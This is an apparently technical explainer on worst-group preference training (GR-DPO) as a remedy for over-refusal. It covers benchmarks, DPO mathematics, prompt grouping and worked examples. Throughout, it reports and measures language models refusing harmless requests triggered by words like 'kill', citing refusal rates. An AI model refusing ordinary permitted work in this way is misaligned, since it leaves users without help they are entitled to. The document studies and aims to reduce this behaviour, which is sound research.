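# Worst-group preference training for balancing refusals across harmful, benign-sensitive and ordinary prompts

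## Over-refusal and training on preference pairs

Over-refusal is when a language model refuses a harmless request, usually because the request's wording resembles that of a harmful one. It is a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to turn down requests for help with things like violence, fraud and self-harm. Worst-group preference training is one proposed remedy. Developers sort the training prompts into groups, give the model pairs of better and worse responses, and focus training on the group with the highest loss, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss over all prompts. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method to handle disagreement between groups of people, and its test on real data used opinion surveys from five countries. Applying the method to refusals is an extension that needs separate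 evidence.

The standard examples of over-refusal come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of 250 harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, refused to say where to buy a can of coke because it mistook the drink for the drug. It also fully or partly refused all 25 questions that put a violent phrase in a plainly safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Programmers run into the problem when they ask how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

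Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of those 250 questions. Newer models do much better on them but still refuse many harder harmless questions. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 5 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest but 67 percent of those in ORBench, a tougher collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused 4 and 31 percent, respectively. Both models refused about 99 percent of malicious prompts. These are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the results can't be generalized to the largest commercial systems.

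Worst-group training requires grouping the prompts, and for refusals they fall naturally into three groups. The harmful group holds prompts that a model should not answer as asked ("How do I blow up a house?"). The benign-sensitive group holds harmless prompts whose wording or subject tends to trigger refusal ("How do I blow up a balloon?"). The ordinary group holds harmless prompts about nothing sensitive ("How do I boil an egg?"). The boundary between the first two groups is partly a matter of policy. Röttger and colleagues mention a question about staging a massacre for a TV show. The question seems innocent, but a developer might reasonably refuse it so that users cannot get harmful instructions by calling them fiction.

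### Refusing on a word

Safety training relies heavily on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and in such data harmful intent and violent vocabulary tend to occur together. If nearly every training prompt containing "kill" ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data equally well by reacting to the word or to the intent, and the word is the simpler signal. The data lack prompts that contain the word without the intent, which are needed to separate the two. Röttger and colleagues call the result lexical overfitting. In 2023 they could offer it only as a likely explanation for over-refusal, since the developers had not published their training data.

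Later work has tested the idea directly. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 harmful prompts, each containing one of five risky words (drug, kill, money, steal, shoot). Every training response explained why the request was bad. For the roughly 51 prompts containing one chosen word, they also added a stock apology to the start of the response. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions per word. When the chosen word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 88 to 72 percent, while its rate on harmless "kill" questions barely changed. When the chosen word was "drug", its rate on harmless "drug" questions fell from 80 to 70 percent, and the equivalent rate for "steal" fell from 64 to 52 percent.

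The effect is real but smaller than some of the figures suggest. Compliance on harmless "money" questions fell by 24 points when "money" was the chosen word, but 18 of those points were lost whichever word was chosen, so 6 are due to the word itself. The drop for "kill" was also 6 points, or three questions out of 50. A separate check by Kim and Kim, on a model trained on apologies followed by explanations, also supports the effect. The part of the prompt that most affected the first word of the response was the risky word in 48 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts, and a part that carried the meaning of the request in only 7.

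Models can learn to associate ordinary phrases, as well as violent words, with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, which may teach a model to link refusal with "create a video" or even "can you help me". They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4 percent of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. When the fine-tuning also included harmless data, with a loss weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the harmful data, it still refused 71 percent. Rewording the cleaned-up prompts to look less like the originals reduced this to 45 percent.

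Both teams got these results by training models to imitate written refusals, without using preference pairs. We can reasonably infer that preference training spreads refusals in the same way, because its harmful prompts have the same skewed vocabulary.

### Preference pairs, the reference policy and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. For the balloon question, the preferred response gives the steps and the rejected one apologizes. For the house question, it is the other way round. Pairs are popular because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one.

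In the older way of using preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to drop the reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, needs only the pairs and a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. This copy is called the reference policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a way of choosing responses), and training keeps the new model from drifting far from it. Ramesh and colleagues use the phrase "reward-free RLHF" for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

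The derivation starts from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which each response has a hidden reward and people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The second is that the ideal model maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal model's probability for each response is then the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

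Solving that relation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is β times a quantity called the margin:

h = log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

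Here π(preferred) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole preferred response, given the prompt, and π_ref(preferred) is the probability that the reference policy gives to the same response. The terms for the rejected response work likewise, and log is the natural logarithm. In words, h is how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. The DPO loss on one pair is

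loss = −log σ(βh)

which is small when the margin is large and positive. The developer sets β, a positive number. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy, because a smaller margin is then enough to reach the same loss.

The margin h measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, so a model can have a positive margin and still refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy gives the balloon instructions a log-probability of −40 and the apology −12. (A short stock phrase is far more probable than any one long answer.) After some training, the figures are −38 and −16. The instructions have gained 2 and the apology has lost 4, so h = 6. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.6), or about 0.44, down from the 0.69 at which every pair starts, since h = 0 before training. Yet the apology is still much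 more probable than the instructions. A lower loss on the benign-sensitive group therefore doesn't prove that the model refuses less often. Measuring the refusal rate requires reading or classifying what the model writes.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, but not on refusals, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### What the average hides

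DPO in its usual form minimizes the average loss over all pairs, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Take a hypothetical training set of 10,000 pairs:

| Group | Pairs | Share of pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Harmful | 1,800 | 18% | 0.3 |
| Benign-sensitive | 200 | 2% | 1.5 |

The overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.324, which would look good to a developer who watches only that number. The worst-group loss, meaning the highest average loss of any group, is 1.5. That is more than double the starting value of 0.69, so if the pairs in that group are alike, training has made the model worse on them. Refusals that spread from the harmful group would produce this pattern.

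Further training on the average loss may not repair the damage. Lowering the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 9,800 pairs would reduce the average even if the loss on the benign-sensitive group rose by 0.4.

DPO partly corrects for group imbalance. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by σ(−βh), which is larger for pairs the model gets wrong. If all pairs within a group have the same loss, this factor is about 0.78 for benign-sensitive pairs, with a loss of 1.5, and 0.26 for the others, with a loss of 0.3. Each benign-sensitive pair therefore has about three times the weight of any other pair. But the other pairs outnumber them 49 to 1, so the 200 benign-sensitive pairs together have about a sixteenth of the weight of the rest.

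The alternative is to choose the model by its worst group. This is a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which means minimizing the loss under the worst data distribution in a stated set. If the set contains every possible mixture of the groups, the objective is

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) = min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and q is a list of group weights, one for each group, none negative and all summing to one. A group weight is the share of the training objective that goes to a group. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest member, and it reaches that member when all the weight sits there. In the table, ordinary training corresponds to weights of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, while the worst mixture puts all the weight on the benign-sensitive group and gives 1.5.

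The mixtures can represent different deployments. Users of a poisons helpline, for example, ask many alarming but innocent questions. If 60 percent of the prompts there were benign-sensitive, the expected loss would be 1.02, three times the training average. A model with a low worst-group loss has a low expected loss under any mixture of the three groups, provided that the prompts within each group resemble those in training.

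Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this objective to neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. They credit group DRO to earlier work. One of their cases resembles keyword refusal. A model must label sentence pairs as agreeing, contradicting or neither, and words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictions. The model can do well on average by relying on these words but fail on the pairs where the pattern does not hold. Their groups combined the true label with the misleading feature, and the three refusal groups follow much the same logic.

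Ramesh and colleagues put the DPO loss into the worst-group objective, which gives GR-DPO, and adjusted the group weights during training according to each group's accumulated loss. They call the general framework GRPO, an abbreviation more often used for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both. That paper puts the worst-group method under differences between annotators, the problem it was first developed for, because people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan may want different answers to the same question. With refusals, everyone may agree that the balloon prompt should be answered and the house prompt refused, but training on one disturbs the response to the other. Ramesh and colleagues name helpful and harmful data as possible groups, but they ran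 no such experiment. They tested GR-DPO only on synthetic data, and their experiment with survey data used a related method with a squared loss instead of a logarithmic one.

They also concede that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and that it offers little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard. When applied to refusals, the worst-group objective also treats a loss of 1.5 on balloon questions the same as a loss of 1.5 on bomb questions, though few developers would consider them equally bad. Röttger and colleagues thought it reasonable to tolerate some over-refusal if that made a model significantly safer.

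Two simpler remedies let the developer state such priorities explicitly. The first fixes the group weights in advance, as Xue and colleagues do with a single coefficient that divides the objective between harmful and harmless data. The second trains the model to be as helpful as possible under a safety constraint that caps harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers as asked. Does training on the worst group balance refusals better than either of them?

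## Sorting prompts into groups and writing the preference pairs

Before a developer can train on the worst group, someone has to decide which group each prompt belongs to and which of two responses to it is better. Ramesh and colleagues did not have to assign groups, because every answer in their opinion surveys was already labeled with a country. Prompts don't come labeled as harmful or benign-sensitive, so the developer has to label them, and the training then treats those labels as correct.

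### Deciding which group a prompt belongs to

Policy determines which prompts the model should not answer as asked, and these form the harmful group. Developers can sort the remaining prompts into benign-sensitive and ordinary by measuring whether models tend to refuse them.

The easiest way to answer the policy question is to go by the source dataset, so that every prompt from a collection of harmful requests counts as harmful. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, taking 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They removed Alpaca prompts that the model plainly refused, because they needed helpful answers to train on. A developer building a benign-sensitive group should keep those prompts, since the group is meant for harmless requests that the model refuses.

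Sorting prompts by source also carries over the source's mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, asked three language-processing practitioners to grade as safe, debatable or unsafe the prompts from nine collections of supposedly harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On average, the graders judged 97 percent of XSTest safe, but only 86 percent of PHTest, an automatically generated collection. They judged 6 percent of PHTest unsafe, so a developer who filed all of it under benign-sensitive would train the model to answer those prompts. Human labels can catch such prompts, but they are slow to collect and labellers disagree. Individual graders rated from about 2 to 10 percent of PHTest unsafe.

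A language model can label far more prompts than people can, but its labels depend heavily on its instructions. Wu, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that their machine-written prompts were harmless. They told it that highly trained workers had written the prompts, although GPT-4o had written them. They also told it that nearly all the prompts were harmless and that it should not assume otherwise unless it was certain. A judge with these instructions will pass some harmful prompts to avoid blocking harmless ones. That is the wrong way to err here, because the preferred response in the benign-sensitive group is full help, so the model would be trained to comply with any harmful prompt placed there. Mislabelled prompts can also distort the group weights.

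Answering the second question means running models on the harmless prompts and seeing which ones they refuse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, kept a machine-written prompt only if at least one of four models refused it. But models differ a good deal in what they refuse. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65 percent of the test prompts in EVOREFUSE and Mistral 7B refused 12 percent, so the same collection would be mostly benign-sensitive for Llama and mostly ordinary for Mistral.

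The natural choice is therefore to test the reference policy itself, which works if it has already had safety training. If it hasn't, it may refuse almost nothing at first and a great deal later, as the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned did. In that case, refusals by other safety-trained models better predict which prompts it will come to refuse. Whichever models the developer uses, the labels should stay fixed during training. If the developer kept re-sorting prompts by what the model currently refuses, the benign-sensitive group would always consist of the remaining failures, and its loss might never fall.

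Dual-use prompts are the hard cases. Someone who asks how to stop a phone from being tracked might be hiding from a violent partner or from the police. Under the grading rules in EVOREFUSE, a prompt is debatable if, for instance, its purpose is unclear or someone could easily adapt the answer to cause harm. The practitioners put between 2 and 8 percent of each collection in this class. Zhang and colleagues argue that, instead of refusing many such prompts outright, models should answer the safe reading in detail and explain their concerns about the unsafe one.

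The simplest way to place a dual-use prompt is by the answer the developer wants. A prompt that should get a full answer is benign-sensitive. A prompt that should get only a partial answer goes in the harmful group, because the model shouldn't answer it as asked, and the preferred response gives safe partial help. If reviewers can't agree on the answer, the developer can leave the prompt out of training and keep it for testing. Neither team compared these options, but setting aside a few percent of the prompts removes little training data.

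### Three groups or forty

A developer could also split the prompts by type of harm. FalseReject covers 44 categories, from personal insults to medical advice and the operation of dangerous machinery. Finer groups would reveal, for example, that a model answers every harmless question about violence in video games but refuses every harmless question about medication. A single benign-sensitive group would show only a moderate loss in that case.

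Finer groups give noisier estimates of each group's average loss. If losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation s, the average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 1, the standard error for the 200 benign-sensitive pairs in the hypothetical training set above is 0.07. If those pairs are split into 40 categories of five, the standard error for each category is 0.45.

Worst-group training makes this worse because it selects the highest loss. Suppose all 40 categories had the same true loss. The highest of 40 normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true value, so one category's loss would appear about 1.0 higher than it is. With only five pairs per category, the normal distribution is a rough guide. The training would then concentrate on that category by chance.

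The training algorithm also magnifies the losses of small groups. Ramesh and colleagues draw each training pair from a group with probability proportional to the group's size, then multiply its loss by N/N_g, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in the group. In a set of 10,000 pairs, the factor is 50 for a group of 200 and 2,000 for a group of five, so a single unusual pair in the smaller group can change the group weights sharply.

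By the same formula, a group needs (s/error)² pairs. With s = 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 pairs and 0.05 takes 400. FalseReject's 15,000 training prompts come to about 340 per category, so splitting that dataset is feasible. With a few hundred benign-sensitive pairs in total, it makes more sense to train on three groups, report results by category and split off a category only if it is failing and has enough pairs. This advice follows from the arithmetic, as nobody in the work described here has compared three groups with forty on refusals.

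There is a good case for a fourth group, harmful requests in bland wording, such as "How do I get my aunt to sign these papers without reading them?" Sagawa and colleagues formed groups by crossing the correct label with a misleading feature, and doing the same here, with alarming wording as the feature, yields this group as well as the other three. A model that refuses only when it sees alarming words would answer the request about the aunt. If most prompts in the harmful group are about bombs and poison, the group's average loss will still be low. Even a developer who keeps to three groups should therefore include plenty of bland prompts in the harmful group.

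### What goes into a pair

Each group has its own rule for which response wins. The examples below are invented.

| Group | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Write a five-star review of my café from a made-up customer." | Declines to invent a customer and drafts a note asking real customers for reviews | Writes the fake review |
| Benign-sensitive | "How do I kill the weeds in my patio?" | Explains how to remove them | Apologizes and says it can't help with killing |
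| Ordinary | "What is 180 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit?" | 356, with the calculation | 324, because it forgot to add 32 |

For the harmful prompt, a plain refusal would also rank above the fake review. In the ordinary pair, both responses try to help, and the more accurate one ranks higher. Training includes ordinary pairs so that the model doesn't get worse at other tasks while it learns when to refuse.

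The rule for benign-sensitive prompts needs to be strict about partial answers. Zhang and colleagues sort responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance, and they count partial compliance as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. That is reasonable for ambiguous requests, but a person asking how to kill weeds doesn't need a warning about violence. In their tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 models gave partial answers to roughly 30 to 40 percent of the harmless prompts. If the reference policy also does this often, the developer can add pairs in which a full answer is preferred to a hedged one.

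The rejected response should be something the model would plausibly write. Training can raise the margin by making the rejected response less likely as well as by making the preferred one more likely. If the rejected text is a strangely worded apology the model would never produce, training can lower the loss by making that text even less likely while the model's usual apology remains. The safest source of rejected responses is the reference policy's own mistakes. A developer should write rejected responses by hand only where the model doesn't make the mistake.

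Preferred refusals need some variety too, given the effect of the stock apologies in Kim and Kim's experiment. If refusals open in different ways and give a reason specific to the request, the model is less likely to learn to attach a fixed phrase to a topic, although this is an inference from imitation training.

### Keeping the group label out of the prompt

Ramesh and colleagues append the group to the prompt, as an index or a short description. This is sensible, even necessary, for opinion surveys, where people in two countries may prefer opposite answers to the same question. If the prompt doesn't name the country, the model has the same margin h between the two answers for both countries, so the loss is −log σ(βh) for one country and −log σ(−βh) for the other. Because σ(βh) and σ(−βh) sum to one, at least one of them is no greater than a half, and its loss is 0.69 or more. DPO starts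 with a loss of 0.69, so the worst-group loss on such questions can't improve unless the model can tell the countries apart. A deployed system may also know which country its user is in.

Refusals are different in both respects. The right response to the patio question doesn't depend on who labelled it, so there is no conflict for a label to resolve. And a user who wants a fake review won't add "group: harmful" to the request. If the label were in the training prompts, the model could reach a low loss in every group by refusing whenever the word "harmful" appeared, without learning to judge the request. Real prompts would then lack the label it relied on. A developer could have a separate classifier label each user's message, but then what the model refuses would depend on the classifier's mistakes.

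Leaving the label out doesn't affect the rest of the method. The training program needs each pair's group to calculate the average losses and weights, but the model doesn't need it as input.

Cues less obvious than the word "harmful" can also reveal a prompt's group, including a system prompt that appears only with harmful examples, a formatting quirk left over from one source dataset, or grammar. In a sample that Wu, Tong and colleagues print, the harmful request is a command to write a fake news article and the harmless one is a question about reducing air pollution. If the whole training set followed this pattern, a model could separate the groups by refusing commands and answering questions.

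### Harmful and harmless prompts in the same wording

The remedy is to make the harmful and harmless prompts differ only in what they ask for. Each harmful prompt can be matched with a harmless one that has the same grammar, length and format and as much of the same vocabulary as possible. A language model can produce these in bulk by rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones, as Xue and colleagues did.

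Wu, Tong and colleagues tested a version of this idea on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote seven framings, each presenting a request in a different setting, and applied all seven to the 250 harmful requests and the 500 harmless ones, so the framing alone does not indicate whether to refuse. They call all the versions of one request an intent group. Each intent group is much smaller than the three groups of prompts and falls entirely within one of them. In training, the model first restated the plain request and then gave its original response to that request.

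Their final method adds two terms to ordinary imitation training. Both use a refusal score s, which compares how strongly the model favours openings such as "Sorry" over openings such as "Sure" at the first word of its response. A positive s means that the model is leaning toward refusal. At each step the method takes three versions of one request and computes

loss = imitation loss + 0.3 × (V + A)

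where V is the variance of the three scores, so that the model makes the same decision however someone frames the request. With s̄ as the average score, A is max(0, 5 − s̄) for harmful requests and max(0, 5 + s̄) for harmless ones. It falls to zero once the model leans the right way by at least 5.

On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusal, Qwen refused 25.7 percent before training. It refused 78.9 percent after a standard form of refusal training and 17.4 percent with the intent-group method. The paper gives few details of the standard training, but its controls show which component made the difference. The second column of figures is the refusal rate on reworded harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, where higher is better.

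| Training | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reworded harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| Harmful examples only | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Harmful and ordinary harmless examples | 72.7 | 40.8 |
| Harmful and harmless examples in shared framings | 76.0 | 43.6 |
| Shared framings, plain request restated | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Shared framings, plain request restated, V and A added | 17.4 | 46.7 |

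With shared framings alone, the model refused more harmless prompts than it did after training only on harmful examples. The large drop in over-refusal required both extra terms, as the refusal rate was 74.5 percent with V alone and 48.7 percent with A alone. Shared framings may not have been enough because the harmless requests were everyday Alpaca instructions, so the training included no harmless prompts that were sensitive in themselves. Matching the wording removes a shortcut, but the model still needs some pressure to answer harmless prompts, which in preference training has to come from the benign-sensitive pairs.

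The 17.4 percent figure is also the best of a mixed set of results. Wu, Tong and colleagues trained three models on two sources of harmful requests, and only Qwen refused fewer OR-Bench prompts after training. With the AdvBench requests, the OR-Bench refusal rate rose from 30.9 to 38.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.1 to 28.5 percent for Mistral 7B. Qwen also refused more of the harmless XSTest questions (16.3 percent, up from 10.7), and changing the 5 in A to 2.5 or 7.5 raised its OR-Bench refusal rate above the starting value.

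The gain in safety is also uncertain. Qwen's refusals of the original SORRY-Bench prompts fell slightly, from 66.4 to 63.4 percent. About 70 percent of the gain on the reworded prompts came from one of the five kinds of rewording, and that kind showed almost no gain when GPT-4o judged the responses instead of a Qwen model. Over-refusal fell under both judges. All of these experiments used imitation training, so they don't show what matched wording would do in DPO or GR-DPO.

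### Data for the benign-sensitive group

Harmful and ordinary prompts are easy to find. FalseReject and EVOREFUSE supply the harder kind.

FalseReject has about 15,000 training prompts with responses and a test set of 1,100. Zhang and colleagues had one language model pick out the people, places, objects and ideas in existing harmful prompts, and a second turn them into requests that sound dangerous but aren't. A third model judged whether each request was really unsafe, and the second used its comments to try again. The team then removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples to 12,000 general ones when training the base version of Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmless prompts it answered at least partly from 57 to 99 percent on FalseReject's own test set and from 45 to 65 percent on OR-Bench. Its safety scores held steady. The gap between the two tests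 suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to FalseReject's style.

The dataset has three drawbacks for preference training. It contains no rejected responses, so a developer has to collect refusals, ideally from the reference policy. Its preferred responses follow a template in which the model distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one, warns about the other and ends by urging caution. This template suits ambiguous prompts but is too cautious for plainly harmless ones, so many of the responses would need rewriting. Zhang and colleagues describe human checks of the test prompts only. The dataset was also built partly from XSTest and OR-Bench, so those two benchmarks are less independent tests of a model trained on it.

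EVOREFUSE is closer to what preference training needs. Its training set has 3,000 prompts, each with a helpful response marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected, both written by GPT-4o. To make the prompts, Wu, Li and colleagues started from a set of safety-training requests, had GPT-4o rewrite them with sensitive words, suspicious context or extreme emotion, and kept the versions that Llama 3.1 8B refused most confidently.

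EVOREFUSE also ran ordinary DPO on these pairs together with harmful examples, and the results are direct evidence that preference pairs can reduce over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 10 to 5 percent on XSTest and from 66 to 23 percent on the EVOREFUSE test set. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its refusal rate stayed at 95 percent according to a classifier, although the share of responses with stock refusal phrases, a cruder measure, fell from 94 to 89 percent. The experiment did not use worst-group training.

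The labels are the main weakness. Wu, Li and colleagues concede that the line between harmless and harmful prompts is partly subjective, and their GPT-4o judge tended to label prompts safe. Their practitioners graded 5 percent of the test prompts debatable and 2 percent unsafe. If the training set has the same proportions, about 60 of its 3,000 pairs reward the model for complying with a harmful request. The prompts were also selected by testing a single model, so developers using a different model should check which prompts it refuses.

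Rewriting only the harmless prompts to be full of rage, despair and violent words can teach the model that an overwrought tone means the request is fine. Rewriting some of the harmful prompts in the same tone would remove that signal.

Wu, Tong and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as having detailed harm categories, severity levels and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single "better" label is ambiguous on a harmful prompt, because the more helpful response is often the more dangerous one. With separate labels, a developer can use the harmlessness preference for the harmful group and the helpfulness preference for the other two. The categories and severity levels could also help to divide the harmful group or show which of its prompts matter most. They don't identify harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the benign-sensitive group has to come from another source.

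Harmlessness preferences record which of two responses is less harmful, but both may be harmful. A pair in which vague instructions for a scam are preferred to precise ones would train the model to give vague instructions. For the harmful group, a developer should keep a pair unchanged only if its preferred response is safe by itself, and otherwise replace that response with a refusal or safe partial help.

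## Training against the worst group

Once every pair has a group label, GR-DPO trains the model, adjusting the group weights as it goes so that pairs from a group with high losses change the model more. Ramesh and colleagues ran no experiments on refusals, so the refusal figures below are calculated from invented losses.

### A game over the group weights

GR-DPO puts the DPO loss into the worst-group objective:

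min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) is the average of −log σ(βh) over the pairs in group g

Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game between two players. One player sets the model's parameters θ to make the weighted loss small, and the other sets the group weights q to make it large. The players are just two update rules that take turns during training. (The same objective results whether the worst case enters when fitting the reward or when optimizing the policy.)

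The weight player's best move is always to put all the weight on the group with the highest current loss. Doing so would make training ignore the harmful group until its loss became the highest, then train only on that group until another group's loss became higher. GR-DPO instead changes the weights gradually.

A game like this can have a Nash equilibrium, a choice of parameters and weights where neither player can do better by changing only its own part. At an equilibrium, only the groups tied for the highest loss can have any weight, because moving weight from a low-loss group to a high-loss one would raise the weighted loss. The objective therefore lets the loss on the harmful group rise until it matches the worst group's. If a model's loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6 on harmful prompts and falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on benign-sensitive ones, the model has improved by this measure, although it has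 got worse on harmful prompts.

At an equilibrium, the parameters also minimize the loss under those weights. A developer who knew the weights in advance could fix them and run ordinary weighted DPO, so GR-DPO amounts to a way of finding them during training. Ramesh and colleagues conclude in the slides for their paper that nobody needs a new preference loss, because carefully weighted DPO and IPO are enough.

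### One training step

The developer chooses starting weights, a step size η_q for the weights and a step size η_θ for the model. Let N be the total number of pairs and N_g the number in group g. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a group at random, with probability N_g/N, and draw one pair from it.
2. Compute the loss on that pair, ℓ = −log σ(βh), using the current model.
3. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q · (N/N_g) · ℓ).
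4. Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to one again, which lowers the weights of the other groups.
5. Change the parameters from θ to θ − η_θ · (N/N_g) · q_g · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and q_g is the new weight.

The published algorithm also projects the parameters back into an allowed set after each step, because the convergence proof needs them to stay bounded.

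The factor N/N_g corrects for how rarely small groups are sampled. A group with 2 percent of the pairs appears about once in 50 steps, and its loss is then multiplied by 50. Over many steps, each group contributes its average loss, whatever its size. If the weights q_g stayed fixed at the groups' shares of the data, (N/N_g) · q_g would equal one for every group, and the steps would be the same as in ordinary DPO.

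The exponential in step 3 keeps every weight positive. It also makes the logarithm of a group's weight rise in proportion to its loss at each draw, so the weights depend on all the loss each group has accumulated since training began. A group that did badly early on keeps a high weight for some time after it improves.

In step 5, the group weight comes on top of the correction that DPO already makes for individual pairs. Written out, the direction of the step is

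−∇ℓ = β σ(−βh) [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

A benign-sensitive pair on which the model still has a negative margin therefore gets a boost from both q_g and σ(−βh).

Ramesh and colleagues' description of the algorithm is evidently missing a minus sign in the loss. They write the loss as log σ(βh), which is never positive. Implemented as written, step 3 would shrink the weight of the worst group fastest, and step 5 would make the preferred response less likely. Their slides and convergence proof both use −log σ(βh), and the convergence result needs a non-negative loss.

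### A worked example

Every pair starts DPO with a loss of 0.69, so the groups' average losses differ only once training begins. Suppose they have reached 0.2 for the harmful group, 0.9 for the benign-sensitive group and 0.6 for the ordinary group, and the weights are still equal. To avoid sampling noise, we update the weights using each group's full average loss and a step size of 0.5.

The multipliers are e^(0.5 × 0.2) = 1.105, e^(0.5 × 0.9) = 1.568 and e^(0.5 × 0.6) = 1.350. Dividing each by their sum, 4.023, gives the weights after one update. The table also shows the weights after five updates if the losses stay the same. The last column gives the size of the step for one pair relative to ordinary DPO, (N/N_g) · q_g, after five updates. It uses the hypothetical training set of 1,800 harmful, 200 benign-sensitive and 8,000 ordinary pairs.

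| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After one update | After five updates | Relative step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.59 |
| Benign-sensitive | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.390 | 0.607 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.287 | 0.36 |

In a real run, the losses would change as the model learned. Suppose the benign-sensitive loss drops to 0.3 after the fifth update while the ordinary loss stays at 0.6. The benign-sensitive group still has about twice the weight of the ordinary group, even though its loss is now half as large. The two weights become equal only after another five updates.

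This delay is more worrying for the harmful group. If the losses stayed at their original values for 20 updates, the harmful group's weight would fall below 0.1 percent, and training would hardly use its pairs. If the group's loss then jumped to 1.5, its weight would take about 23 more updates to match that of the benign-sensitive group. The model might comply with more harmful prompts in the meantime, so a developer should measure harmful compliance throughout training and not rely on the weights to correct it.

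### Noisy steps from small groups

Computing the full average losses takes a pass over all 10,000 pairs, so the algorithm works from one pair at a time. This causes a problem for the group of 200 benign-sensitive pairs, because its factor N/N_g is 50. With a step size of 0.5, a single pair from this group with a loss of 0.9 multiplies the group's weight by e^22.5, or about six billion.

After that one draw, the benign-sensitive group has practically all the weight. Its next draw comes about 50 steps later. By then, the ordinary pairs have raised their own group's weight by a factor of about three million, which is still far too little to catch up. Harmful and ordinary pairs would then barely affect the model, while each benign-sensitive pair, drawn about once in 50 steps, would move it 50 times as far as in ordinary DPO.

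The weights need a much smaller step size to avoid jumping around, but this makes them react slowly. To keep one benign-sensitive draw from raising its group's weight by more than 10 percent, η_q has to be about 0.002. The weights then take about 1,250 steps to move as far as they did in the five full updates of the worked example, and the harmful group's delay grows from 23 updates to about 5,800 steps.

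A smaller η_q doesn't reduce the noise that the factor of 50 in step 5 adds to the model updates. Training on batches helps only a little, because a batch of 64 random pairs contains one or two benign-sensitive pairs on average, and more than a quarter of such batches contain none.

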